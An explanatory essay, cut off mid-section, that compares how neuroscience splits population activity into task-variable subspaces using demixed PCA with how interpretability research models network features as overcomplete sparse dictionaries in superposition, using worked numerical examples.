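# Task-variable subspaces and overcomplete sparse dictionaries as models of neural features

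## Two ways to break population activity into parts

A neural representation is the pattern of activity that carries information about a network's input or its coming behaviour, whether the network is in a brain or a computer. Researchers first studied these patterns one neuron at a time, asking what makes each neuron fire. This is difficult in much of the cortex and in most artificial networks, because one neuron often responds to several things. Neuroscientists and researchers who study trained networks have therefore turned to the joint activity of many neurons, which both groups try to write as a sum of simpler parts.

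Neuroscientists usually break population activity into a handful of parts, one for each variable of the experiment, such as the stimulus or the animal's decision. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the internal workings of trained networks, usually look for thousands of parts, nearly all of them absent at any given moment. The histories of the two approaches overlap more than this difference suggests. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the main tool of interpretability researchers back to research on sparse coding and dictionary learning that began in the 1990s.

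### A unit that mixes and a population that separates

A unit here is a single neuron, biological or artificial. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) reanalyses a standard example of units that respond to more than one task variable. A monkey feels two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and presses one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. Among 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex, many change their firing rate with the frequency of the first vibration, with the decision, or with both. *Joint encoding of stimulus and decision in monkey primary visual cortex* (Yiling, Klon-Lipok and Singer, 2023) reports a similar mixture in a sensory area, where population responses carry information about which test stimulus was shown and, slightly later but before the animal moves, about the choice it will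 make.

A unit like this is ambiguous when taken alone. Here are invented firing rates, in spikes per second, for three units in a simplified task with two stimuli and two buttons:

| Stimulus | Decision | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | left | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| high | left | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| low | right | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| high | right | 18 | 12 | 8 |

Unit 1 fires at 14 when the stimulus is high and the decision is left, and also when the stimulus is low and the decision is right, so an experimenter recording only unit 1 could not tell these conditions apart. Weighted sums of the rates of units 1, 2 and 3 separate the two variables. Twice unit 1 plus twice unit 2 plus unit 3 is 50 for a low stimulus and 68 for a high one, whatever the decision. Twice unit 1 minus unit 2 minus twice unit 3 is −10 for a left decision and 8 for a right one, whatever the stimulus. A downstream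 neuron that adds up its inputs with either set of weights recovers one variable regardless of the other, although every unit responds to both.

The rates of all N units at one moment form the activity vector $x$, a point in a space with one axis per unit. For a low stimulus and a right decision, $x$ is (14, 8, 6). Changing the stimulus from low to high adds (4, 4, 2) to $x$, whatever the decision. Changing the decision from left to right adds (4, −2, −4), whatever the stimulus. A feature is a property of the input or the behaviour that the activity carries, and its feature direction is the pattern across units that adds to the activity in proportion to the feature's value. The two directions here are at right angles (4×4 − 4×2 − 2×4 = 0), so a readout with weights proportional to one direction is unaffected by changes along the other. Two features can also be read out separately when their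 directions are not at right angles, provided the directions do not lie along the same line, but the weights can then no longer be proportional to the direction they read.

With real recordings, experimenters have to estimate the directions. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), a review of population methods, describes one way to do this. Experimenters fit each neuron's rate as a baseline plus a weighted sum of the task variables, which are the quantities they control or monitor. The weights for one variable across all neurons form that variable's direction. On the invented data, this procedure returns (4, 4, 2) and (4, −2, −4).

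A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart, defined by one, two or more independent directions, with baseline activity as the origin. A task variable's variable-aligned subspace is the set of all directions along which activity changes when that variable changes. It may include more than one direction because the variable's effect on the population can change during a trial or vary nonlinearly with the variable's value.

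### Linear and nonlinear mixed selectivity

A unit has mixed selectivity when it responds to more than one task variable. The mixing is linear if the effects add and nonlinear if they interact. All three units in the table mix linearly. For example, unit 3 fires at 8 for a high stimulus and a right decision, which is its baseline of 10, plus 2 for the stimulus, minus 4 for the decision. If only that rate changed, to 20, no sum of a stimulus effect and a decision effect could reproduce the unit's four rates. *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual test for nonlinear mixing, which is to add products of the variables to the regression and check whether they improve predictions on held-out data.

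The difference affects what a downstream neuron can compute. If every unit mixes linearly, the four conditions lie in a plane, however many units there are. No set of weights can then make a neuron fire for low–left and high–right but stay silent for the other two conditions. Because effects add, the weighted sums for the first two conditions have the same total as those for the other two, so the first pair cannot both be above a threshold while the second pair are both below it. Raising unit 3 to 20 moves one corner out of the plane, and the four points form a tetrahedron. Unit 3 minus units 1 and 2 is now −10 for the two wanted conditions and −16 for the others. The decision is still easy to read, since unit 1 minus unit 2 is 0 for left and 6 for right.

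These labels depend on which variables the experimenter chooses. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to written praise and to spoken praise. It has linear mixed selectivity for those two variables, but if its firing rate follows the total amount of praise, it has pure selectivity for praise. Both descriptions are valid, so the number of mixed neurons counted in a brain area depends partly on the experimenter's choice.

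### Three kinds of dimension

"Dimension" has at least three meanings in this literature, and claims that populations are "low-dimensional" or "high-dimensional" often conflate them. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) separates them as follows.

The ambient dimension is the number of units, N, and does not depend on how the activity is organised. The embedding dimension is the number of linear dimensions that the activity fills, which is two for the flat figure above and three for the tetrahedron. The intrinsic dimension is the number of continuous coordinates needed to locate a point within the activity, even if the activity lies on a curved surface. A ring has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it. A flat ring has an embedding dimension of two, but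 a bent ring can fill many more dimensions while its intrinsic dimension stays at one.

Jazayeri and Ostojic cite recordings from mouse head-direction cells, which track where the animal's head points, as a real example of a ring with an embedding dimension far above one. In practice, both intrinsic and embedding dimension have to be estimated, and most methods seem to overestimate them when the data are noisy. The estimate of embedding dimension also depends on how much of the variance one wants to capture (80% is a common choice).

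### The shared equation

Both models start from the same expression. With the baseline subtracted,

$$x \approx \sum_{i=1}^{K} z_i\, w_i$$

where K is the number of features, $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its feature direction. In the monkey example K is 2, $z_1$ is 0 or 1 for a low or high stimulus, and $w_1$ is (4, 4, 2). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write the same sum for artificial networks. They add that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input; only the step from feature values to activity has to be linear.

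The equation allows many different decompositions. It fits the nonlinear version of unit 3 if "high stimulus and right decision" counts as a third feature, with direction (0, 0, 12) and a value of zero in the other three conditions. An interaction between two variables in one description is thus an extra feature in the other. The equation also holds exactly if each unit is its own feature, but that decomposition is useless. Each model makes a substantive claim only through the restrictions it puts on K, the values and the directions.

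One restriction is on how often features are present. Features are sparse when only a few of them, k out of K, are nonzero on any one input, and dense when many are. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives the example of books in a library. Every book has a value for "language" and "genre", while "is in Hindi" and "is fantasy" are zero for most books, and describing books with features of the second kind takes many more of them. The boundary between sparse and dense is a convention. For example, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) counts a learned feature as dense if it is active on more than a tenth of inputs.

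The other restriction is on the number of feature directions. A set of feature directions is called a dictionary, and each direction is an atom. A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the space they lie in has dimensions, so whether it is overcomplete depends on which space is meant. Three different directions in a plane are overcomplete for the plane, but not for the activity space of a thousand units that contains it. With an overcomplete dictionary, many different sets of values can add up to the same $x$, so another criterion, usually sparsity, is needed to choose among them.

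The middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, have 2,304 dimensions, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026). A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activity vectors from a wide hidden layer in which few entries are active. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses published sparse autoencoders for this model. They have roughly 16,000 hidden entries for each model layer, or about seven per dimension, and about 100 are active at a time.

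The equation is approximate, and both methods can leave much of the activity unexplained. Two components from a regression on stimulus and decision explained 22% of the variance in the monkey data of Kobak and colleagues. The Gemma autoencoders left between 6% and 53% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

| | Subspace model | Dictionary model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | A few, far below the number of units | Typically several times the number of units |
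| Labels | Task variables label the data before the fit | No labels in the fit; researchers name the features afterwards |
| Value on every input? | Yes: each trial has a stimulus and a decision | No: nearly all features are zero |
| Basic part | A subspace for each variable | A single direction for each feature |

The rows describe typical practice, and a method can have some of these properties without the others. For example, Bayones and colleagues mention sparse component analysis, a method for brain recordings that uses no task labels and looks for factors active only briefly, but keeps them at right angles and so cannot find an overcomplete set. The two kinds of part can also be converted into each other to some extent. If data come from a mixture of many small subspaces, one can pool the directions that span each subspace into a single dictionary. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation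 Learning* (2026) explains that this dictionary is overcomplete if the mixture is rich enough.

### Why a mixed unit does not prove superposition

Interpretability researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. Chan mentions neurons in vision models that fire for "poetry" and for "dice". On a plot of responses, such a unit can look like a prefrontal neuron with mixed selectivity, and some authors treat the two terms as near-synonyms. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), for example, use the phrase "origin story of mixed selectivity" in the subtitle of *What Causes Polysemanticity?* However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that analyses of mixed selectivity give every task variable a value on each trial, whereas the standard models of superposition assume features that are mostly zero.

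Superposition is the storage of features along overlapping directions from which their values can still be read, typically with more features than units. Superposition would make units polysemantic, but polysemantic units don't imply superposition, because a rotation can also produce them. Suppose two units represent two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each unit responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), makes each unit respond to both features. But the directions are still at right angles, there are still two features in two dimensions, and reversing the rotation restores the original code exactly. The three invented units likewise all mix features without superposition. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls such a rotation a trivial way for a representation to be distributed, because the geometry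 has not changed.

A reasonable objection is that crowding may be to blame when features in artificial networks don't line up with the unit axes. These networks usually apply their nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes the axes special and gives features some reason to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues accept that the axes are special, but hold that this only encourages alignment and does not guarantee it. Lecomte and colleagues show that polysemantic units can arise incidentally in training even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own. Chan still suspects that superposition causes a substantial share of the polysemanticity in real models, but admits to having no concrete demonstration of the alternative in one. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained network.

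The angles between feature directions would be better evidence than the responses of single units, but measuring them requires already knowing which directions are the features. Task-variable subspaces and overcomplete sparse dictionaries may describe the same kind of representation, which looks simpler in laboratory tasks than in natural text because fewer things vary. Alternatively, they may make incompatible claims about what the parts of a representation are. Both could also be wrong about the parts, if networks compute with something that is neither a single direction nor a single named variable.

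## The subspace model: a few task variables spread across many neurons

In a laboratory task, the experimenter knows most of what is supposed to vary: which stimulus appeared, what the animal chose and how much of the trial has passed. The subspace model uses these known quantities as the features in the shared equation and estimates one or more directions for each. Its proponents argue that these directions are separate enough for a downstream neuron to recover each variable, even though single neurons mix the variables.

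This separation is not guaranteed, since the directions could lie along the same line. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014), in *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, therefore treat successful separation as a finding about the recordings. They add that a brain could use it, since a neuron already weights its inputs at the synapses and sums them in its dendrites. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, similarly count information as accessible if a single unit that sums weighted inputs and applies a threshold could use it. They note that the retina holds all the information needed to recognise an object, but that only something as complicated as the visual system can extract it.

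Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) is a method for finding such weights. It produces components, which are weighted sums of the neurons' firing rates. Each component should vary with one task variable and hardly at all with the others.

### Splitting the activity by averaging

The fingertip experiment had six frequencies for the first vibration and two possible decisions, making 12 conditions. For each neuron, Kobak and colleagues averaged the spikes over all trials of a condition to get a firing rate at each moment in the trial. They then subtracted the neuron's overall mean and split the rates into terms by averaging across conditions. The condition-independent term is the average over all 12 conditions at each moment, so it depends only on time. The stimulus term is the average over both decisions for a given frequency, minus the condition-independent term. The decision term is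 calculated the same way, but by averaging over frequencies for a given decision. What remains of a condition's rate after subtracting these three terms is the interaction between stimulus and decision. The difference between a single trial and the average for its condition is noise.

Unit 3 from the invented data shows the arithmetic, without the time axis. In the nonlinear version, its four rates are 10, 12, 6 and 20, with a mean of 12. It averages 8 for low stimuli and 16 for high ones, so its stimulus term is −4 or +4. It averages 11 for left decisions and 13 for right ones, so its decision term is −1 or +1. For a high stimulus and a right decision, the mean and these two terms add up to 12 + 4 + 1 = 17. The actual rate is 20, so the interaction is 3.

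For the whole population, let $X$ be the table of firing rates, with one row per neuron and one column for each moment of each trial. The split is then

$$X = X_{t} + X_{ts} + X_{td} + X_{tsd} + X_{\text{noise}}$$

where t, s and d stand for time, stimulus and decision. A standard analysis of variance would separate the constant effect of the stimulus from the way that effect changes over time. Kobak and colleagues pool the two, because they expect every component to change over time anyway. If all conditions have the same number of trials, the terms are uncorrelated, and the total variance is the sum of the variances of the terms. Animals rarely make every choice equally often, so in practice the analysis uses the condition averages and gives each condition equal weight.

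### Separate weights for reading and for rebuilding

A downstream neuron cannot do this averaging. It receives one trial at a time and has no access to the trials on which the animal chose differently. dPCA therefore finds weights that turn the full activity, noise included, into an estimate of one term. For each term $\phi$ it minimises

$$L_\phi = \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X \rVert^2$$

where the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of all squared entries. $D_\phi$ contains the readout weights, which lead from the neurons to a few components, and $F_\phi$ contains the reconstruction weights, which lead from the components back to the neurons. Because the terms are uncorrelated, the loss equals

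$$L_\phi = \lVert X_\phi - F_\phi D_\phi X_\phi \rVert^2 + \lVert F_\phi D_\phi (X - X_\phi) \rVert^2$$

The left part measures how much of the variable's activity the components miss, and the right part measures how much noise and other variables' activity they include.

A two-neuron example shows why reading out a variable and reconstructing the population's activity can require different weights. Suppose a stimulus and a decision each take the values −1 and 1, with all four combinations equally common. The stimulus moves the activity along (1, 0), and the decision moves it along (1, 1). Using (1, 0) as the readout weights gives only the first neuron's rate, which is the stimulus plus the decision. The weights (1, −1) cancel the decision and recover the stimulus exactly. Reconstructing the activity from that value still requires (1, 0), because the stimulus moves the activity in that direction.

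Kobak and colleagues used the same orthogonal axes for both purposes in an older version of the method. They stopped doing this after seeing datasets in which the subspaces were far from orthogonal. On one of the datasets below, the older version found no decision components.

The new loss has an exact solution through reduced-rank regression, which is ordinary regression with a cap on the number of components:

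1. Find the best linear prediction of the term from the full activity, with no cap. Its weights are $A = X_\phi X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1}$.
2. Run a principal component analysis on the prediction $AX$ and keep the $q$ directions with the most variance as the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Set $F_\phi = U$ and $D_\phi = U^\top A$.

In the two-neuron example, step 1 gives a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0). All of the prediction's variance lies along (1, 0), which becomes the reconstruction direction, and step 3 returns (1, −1) as the readout. A larger $q$ adds components without changing those already found. Kobak and colleagues also penalise large weights to prevent overfitting, though on their data the penalty made almost no difference.

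### What dPCA adds to PCA and discriminant analysis

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sums that best reconstruct all of the activity, without using labels. Its first six components explain 69% of the variance in the fingertip data, compared with 22% for the two regression components. But many PCA components vary with time, stimulus and decision at once, so they still have the mixing that made single neurons hard to interpret.

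Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) uses labels to find the weights that best separate the classes, ignoring how far apart they were to begin with. In a toy example from Kobak and colleagues, two stimuli evoke similar activity and a third evokes very different activity, but LDA spaces all three equally. dPCA keeps similar stimuli close together because its weights are chosen to predict the average activity of each class, rather than which class a data point belongs to, as in LDA.

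This advantage over LDA made little difference on the actual recordings. Running LDA separately for each term gave components very similar to dPCA's in all four datasets, possibly because the responses to different stimuli were evenly spaced and every decision was binary. The gain over PCA was much clearer. Kobak and colleagues score a component by the largest share of its variance that comes from a single term. With four terms, this score can range from 0.25 to 1. On the fingertip data, the first 15 components average 0.98 with dPCA and 0.76 with PCA, while single neurons average 0.55.

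One could also run PCA on each averaged term separately. The resulting components would be perfectly separated by construction, but they depend on averages over many trials, so a downstream neuron could not compute them.

### Four sets of recordings

Kobak and colleagues applied dPCA to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys and the orbitofrontal cortex of rats.

| Task | Animals | Neurons | Conditions |
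|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two vibrations on a fingertip | 2 monkeys | 832 | 12 |
| Report whether two squares appeared in the same place | 2 monkeys | 956 | 10 |
| Go to the water port that an odour indicates | 5 rats | 437 | 4 |
| The same, with mixtures of two odours | 3 rats | 214 | 8 |

In all four datasets, the dPCA components captured almost as much variance as the same number of PCA components. I think this is the best single piece of evidence for the model, because components restricted to one variable each would have captured much less variance if the population's main directions of variation had been inseparable blends of stimulus and decision.

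However, 65–90% of the signal variance (the variance left after allowing for noise in the averages) came from condition-independent activity, which follows the same course through the trial whatever the animal perceives or chooses. Part of this activity is probably a general rise in firing during some periods of the trial. Kobak and colleagues speculate that breathing, pupil size, body movements and other uncontrolled variables may also contribute if they are synchronized with the task. "Time" would then stand for several unmeasured variables, and the short list of task variables would account for only a minority of the neurons' activity.

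The fingertip data have several stimulus components because the direction along which the population represents the first vibration rotates somewhat during the delay. Other extra components are probably artefacts, because the experimenters recorded most of the neurons in different sessions and response timing varies a little between sessions. If neuron $i$ follows a signal $z(t)$ with strength $a_i$ and a small time shift $\tau_i$, its rate is roughly $a_i z(t) + a_i \tau_i z'(t)$. One signal then produces a second component shaped like the signal's rate of change, and the second and third decision components look much like this.

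dPCA does not force the directions for different variables to be at right angles, but most of them were close to it. Of 277 pairs of reconstruction axes that belonged to different terms, 38 (14%) were significantly non-orthogonal. Leaving out the time axes, the count was 8 of 53. The criterion is fairly sensitive. With 832 neurons, the cosine of the angle has to exceed about 0.11, which corresponds to an angle below roughly 83 degrees, and the two sets of weights also have to pass a correlation test that outlying neurons cannot easily sway.

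Near-orthogonality can easily arise by chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Kobak and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014, suggesting that each variable reaches the neurons through its own independent set of weights. They also note that orthogonal directions are arguably the easiest to read out. The angles alone can't show whether the cortex makes its directions nearly orthogonal for easier readout or whether they are that way by chance.

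The neurons showed no sign of forming specialised groups either. If some neurons handled the stimulus and others the decision, the reconstruction weights for a component should be near zero in one group and large in the other. In every dataset, the weights instead had a single peak centred on zero. A clustering algorithm applied to each neuron's weights on the first 15 components also found only one cluster in every dataset. In these tests, each neuron appeared to be a random mixture of the components.

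Researchers still have to interpret the components after the fit, because some do not match the labels chosen beforehand. In the task with two squares, the location of the second square follows from the location of the first and whether they match, so its effect appears as a strong interaction between stimulus and decision. Kobak and colleagues call these interaction components "stimulus components in disguise". In the odour tasks, the interaction between odour and choice amounts to whether the rat was right, so the components in this term track reward. With odour mixtures, one of them varies before the reward arrives in a way that fits the rat's confidence in its choice.

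Experimenters had also recorded from the prefrontal cortex before training the monkeys on the task with two squares. The monkeys saw the same squares with the same timing, but they received no cue and had nothing to decide. The leading stimulus and interaction components resembled those after training. Decision components were absent, as expected without a decision. Memory components were also absent, which I find more informative because the delay was the same before training. The sustained activity therefore seems to come from having learned the task rather than from having seen the squares.

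Other work broadly supports the subspace model. *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, a review, describes recordings in which colour, motion and choice were separable in the prefrontal population but intermixed in single neurons. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys compared two numbers, and their "same" or "different" decision occupied a low-dimensional subspace that did not depend on which numbers they had seen. The decision could also be read out for new pairs of numbers. dPCA is still used, for example on human neurons in *Neuronal population representation of human emotional memory* and to compare three tasks in *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes*.

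### Nonlinear mixing and high dimension

Mixed selectivity does not imply that activity in the prefrontal cortex is low-dimensional, although a reader could easily conclude that from a plot of a dozen clean components. When the mixing is nonlinear and differs between neurons, it increases the dimensionality.

Higher-dimensional activity lets a downstream neuron divide the conditions in more ways. Four conditions can be divided into "fire" and "stay silent" in 16 ways. A neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum can produce 14 of these from the flat arrangement in the earlier example, and all 16 from the tetrahedron. Fusi and colleagues explain that the number of divisions such a neuron can produce grows exponentially with the dimension of the activity, so a simple readout can learn many different responses from a high-dimensional population. The neurons must also differ from one another,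 because a thousand neurons with the same interaction between stimulus and decision would add only one dimension.

The main evidence comes from a memory task. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, researchers coined the term "mixed selectivity" for this task. Two monkeys saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember the objects and their order. The first object was one of four, and the second was one of the remaining three. In some blocks of trials, the monkeys then had to recognise the sequence when it came up again. In others, they had to look at the two objects, in the right order, in an array of three. With the two tasks, this makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. The researchers analysed 237 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex.

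Noise inflates direct estimates of dimension, so the researchers instead estimated how many of the $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) ways of dividing the conditions a linear readout could learn and then reproduce on held-out trials. They took the base-2 logarithm of this estimate as the dimension. This convention counts the offset from the origin as a dimension, so a tetrahedron has four dimensions rather than three.

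In the delay after the second object, the estimated dimensionality rose as the readout included more neurons and levelled off near 24, the maximum possible with 24 conditions. In the earlier delay, when the monkeys had seen only one object and there were 8 conditions, it levelled off near 8. The researchers also simulated neurons that each responded to one variable, with noise matched to the recordings. In the later delay, the dimensionality of these neurons stayed below its maximum of 8: three dimensions for the first object, three for the second, one for the type of task and one for the offset. Mixing the variables linearly would not raise this maximum. The recorded neurons therefore supported at least $2^{16}$, or about 65,000, times as many responses as the simulated ones.

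The upper end of the curve is an extrapolation. To go beyond 237 neurons, the researchers created additional ones by swapping the object labels on recorded neurons, after checking that this did not add dimensions of its own. Two other results do not depend on the height of the plateau:

- The researchers added noise that made each neuron's average response the same for both types of task, so that no neuron distinguished the two on average. A linear readout could still tell which task the monkey was doing, from the way neurons responded to particular combinations. Its accuracy started at chance and rose as the monkey took in more objects. Similar tests worked for the identity of each object.
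- In the version of the task where monkeys looked at the objects in order, the dimension was lower on trials where they made a mistake. The researchers ruled out differences in the number of trials, in average firing rates and in the variability of single neurons as explanations. This is still a correlation, but it suggests that the extra dimensions matter to the animal.

I don't think these results conflict with those of Kobak and colleagues. dPCA ranks components by variance, whereas the count of divisions reflects any reliable difference between conditions, however small. The extra dimensions come from interactions, which dPCA puts in a separate term. A population can therefore carry the stimulus and the decision along a few prominent directions and still have many weaker directions that a downstream neuron could use. The review that discusses the origin of the term reports that purely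 linear mixing has been found only marginally in recordings, so some of these weaker directions should usually be present.

High-dimensional representations also have drawbacks. Suppose an animal has to tell whether a sound is louder in its left or right ear. Only the difference between the ears matters, and Fusi and colleagues show that a readout trained on a few noisy examples does better if it uses only that difference. Tye and colleagues add that a simple circuit can't hold every possible mixture of variables at once, because the number of neurons needed grows combinatorially. They propose that brain rhythms and neuromodulators select which variables the neurons mix at a given time.

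### How learning changes the mixture

If high dimension is useful for learning what a task requires and low dimension is useful afterwards, the better description might depend on when one records. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, tested this by recording from the first session of a new task onwards. Two macaques saw a colour and then a shape. Blue followed by a square and green followed by a diamond led to a reward, and the other two pairings did not. The shapes also varied in width, but width did not affect the reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen's fixation point, and the researchers measured learning by how much more often the monkeys broke off unrewarded trials than rewarded ones.

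Across 376 neurons, selectivity for colour, shape and their combination was initially close to a random mixture, and a linear readout could decode all three. In the last of four training stages, colour, shape and width were harder to decode, while the combination that predicted reward was as easy to decode as before. The readout's average accuracy across all 35 ways of splitting the eight conditions into equal halves had also fallen.

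Expecting a reward could produce this pattern by itself. In a second experiment, Wójcik and colleagues added two new colours that played the same roles as blue and green. They looked at the period before the shape appeared, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming. Early on, neurons that distinguished blue from green did not distinguish the new colours in a consistent way. By the end, the same neurons tended to distinguish both pairs, and a readout trained on one pair worked on the other.

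This seems to conflict with the 24 dimensions in the object memory task, where the monkeys were also well trained. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the training method may explain the difference. Their monkeys faced the complete task from the beginning, and the irrelevant information stayed irrelevant. Many other experiments build a task up in pieces or switch between blocks, which gives an animal reason to track information that doesn't currently matter.

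The trained population in this experiment fits the subspace model well because a few task variables account for much of what a readout can decode. But the variable that survived in the first experiment was the combination of colour and shape, so dPCA with "colour" and "shape" as labels would capture it in the interaction term.

### What the model presupposes

Researchers have to choose the task variables before fitting dPCA. If another variable affects the neurons, dPCA has no term for it. Its effects end up in the noise if they vary from trial to trial, or in the condition-independent term if they happen at the same point in every trial.

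The data must also include every combination of the variables. Rats that smelled a pure odour almost never went to the wrong port, so Kobak and colleagues had to exclude pure odours from the fit to the last dataset. One can fill such gaps by assuming that each neuron responds linearly to the variables, but dPCA was meant to avoid such assumptions. The requirement is much harder to meet with many variables, because the number of combinations grows exponentially, as does the number of interaction terms. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations. Kobak and colleagues needed about 100 neurons to separate time, stimulus and decision, and they expect that more variables would take more neurons. For many variables, they recommend going back to regressions on single neurons.

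Every variable needs a value on every trial, because a trial without one cannot be included in the averages. Laboratory tasks are designed to meet this requirement. One could give absent properties a value of zero, so that a library book not in Hindi gets a zero for Hindi, but two rare properties hardly ever occur together, so some combinations would again have too few trials to average.

The number of cleanly separable components cannot exceed the number of neurons. If $w_3$ is a weighted sum of $w_1$ and $w_2$, any readout unaffected by changes along $w_1$ and $w_2$ is also unaffected by changes along $w_3$, so it cannot isolate the third feature. To separate every feature from all the others, no direction may be a weighted sum of the rest, and a space with N dimensions can hold at most N such directions. Kobak and colleagues give the extreme case of a single recorded neuron, which may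 respond strongly to several variables even though its activity alone cannot distinguish them. With hundreds of neurons, 15 components is well below this limit. The limit also applies only to readouts that must work for every possible combination of feature values. If nearly all the values are zero at any moment, an approximate readout may be good enough, and the number of features can exceed the number of neurons.

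## The dictionary model: more feature directions than neurons, few active at once

A language model has to represent very many concepts, but any one piece of text uses only a small fraction of them. The dictionary model therefore lets feature directions overlap.

Elhage and colleagues give the fullest case for this view. Most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, so a feature that lies along a direction is easy to use because a single unit in the next layer can pick it out. A space of N dimensions has room for only N directions at exact right angles, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with N. Elhage and colleagues infer that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger network in which every feature has its own unit. This leads to their preferred working definition of a feature as a property to which a sufficiently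 large network would reliably devote a unit, though they admit that the definition is slightly circular.

### From natural images to toy networks

The mathematics comes from research on vision and signal processing. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field broke natural images into sparse combinations of learned patterns. According to Barez and colleagues, this line of work found a surprising match between the resulting signals and the activity of cells in the primary visual cortex. Later researchers applied sparse coding to the internals of language systems. Shi and colleagues describe a 2018 result on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words. The result is that, under a certain model of how text arises, the vector of an ambiguous word is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, and sparse coding can recover those sense vectors.

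Elhage and colleagues asked whether training alone would lead a network to store features this way. They trained small networks to compress five invented features of unequal importance into two dimensions and rebuild all five values. To rebuild a value, the network takes a weighted sum and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. These results are clear evidence that ordinary training can produce superposition, but they come only from networks whose features the researchers had defined.

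### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the mechanism for two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. One unit stores both in opposite directions, as $x = z_1 - z_2$. Applying a ReLU to $x$ reads back the first feature, and applying it to $-x$ reads back the second.

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $x$ | Estimate of $z_1$ | Estimate of $z_2$ | Share of inputs at $p = 0.01$ |
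|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.01% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |

The readout fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the unit looks the same as when neither is active. This happens with probability $p^2$, which is one input in 10,000 at $p = 0.01$ and every input at $p = 1$.

The variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, so the share of it that the readout explains is

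$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$ and falls to zero at $p = 0.5$. At $p = 1$ the features never vary, so there is no variance to explain.

Without the ReLU, the result is much worse. The best linear estimate of $z_1$ is $p + x/2$. At $p = 0.01$, this gives 0.51 when only the first feature is active. When only the second is active, it gives −0.49, but the correct value is 0. Half of the variation in $x$ comes from the other feature, so a linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

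A network could also use the unit only for the first feature and always output the average for the second, which would give a total squared error of $p(1-p)$, or 0.0099 at $p = 0.01$. Sharing the unit and using the ReLU reduces the error to $2p^2$, or 0.0002 at the same $p$. Sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below one third. With a linear readout, sharing gives an error of $p(1-p)$, the same as not sharing.

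*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a general version for equally important features in a close relative of the toy network. With a linear readout, no arrangement of directions recovers more than about N features' worth of signal, which perpendicular directions already achieve. A readout that cubes each weighted sum shrinks small values far more than large ones. With this readout, the network can recover on the order of N³ features' worth of signal, provided each feature is active with a probability below roughly 1/N³. Superposition therefore depends on both sparse features and a nonlinear readout.

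### Interference between overlapping directions

With more features and dimensions, each feature usually overlaps slightly with many others. Reading feature $i$ with weights $v_i$ gives

$$v_i \cdot x = (v_i \cdot w_i)\, z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\, z_j$$

The first term is the wanted signal and the sum is interference. A feature contributes to the interference only if it is active and its direction is not at right angles to the readout weights.

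Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show how interference grows with the number of active features. Let each direction have length 1 and serve as its own readout weights, so that the overlap $w_i \cdot w_j$ between any two different directions is −½. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readouts are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU removes the two errors. If the first two are active, each with value 1, the readouts are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU output has the right features active but at half their values. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no readout can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

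Shi and colleagues describe a way to measure how much room each feature takes up:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

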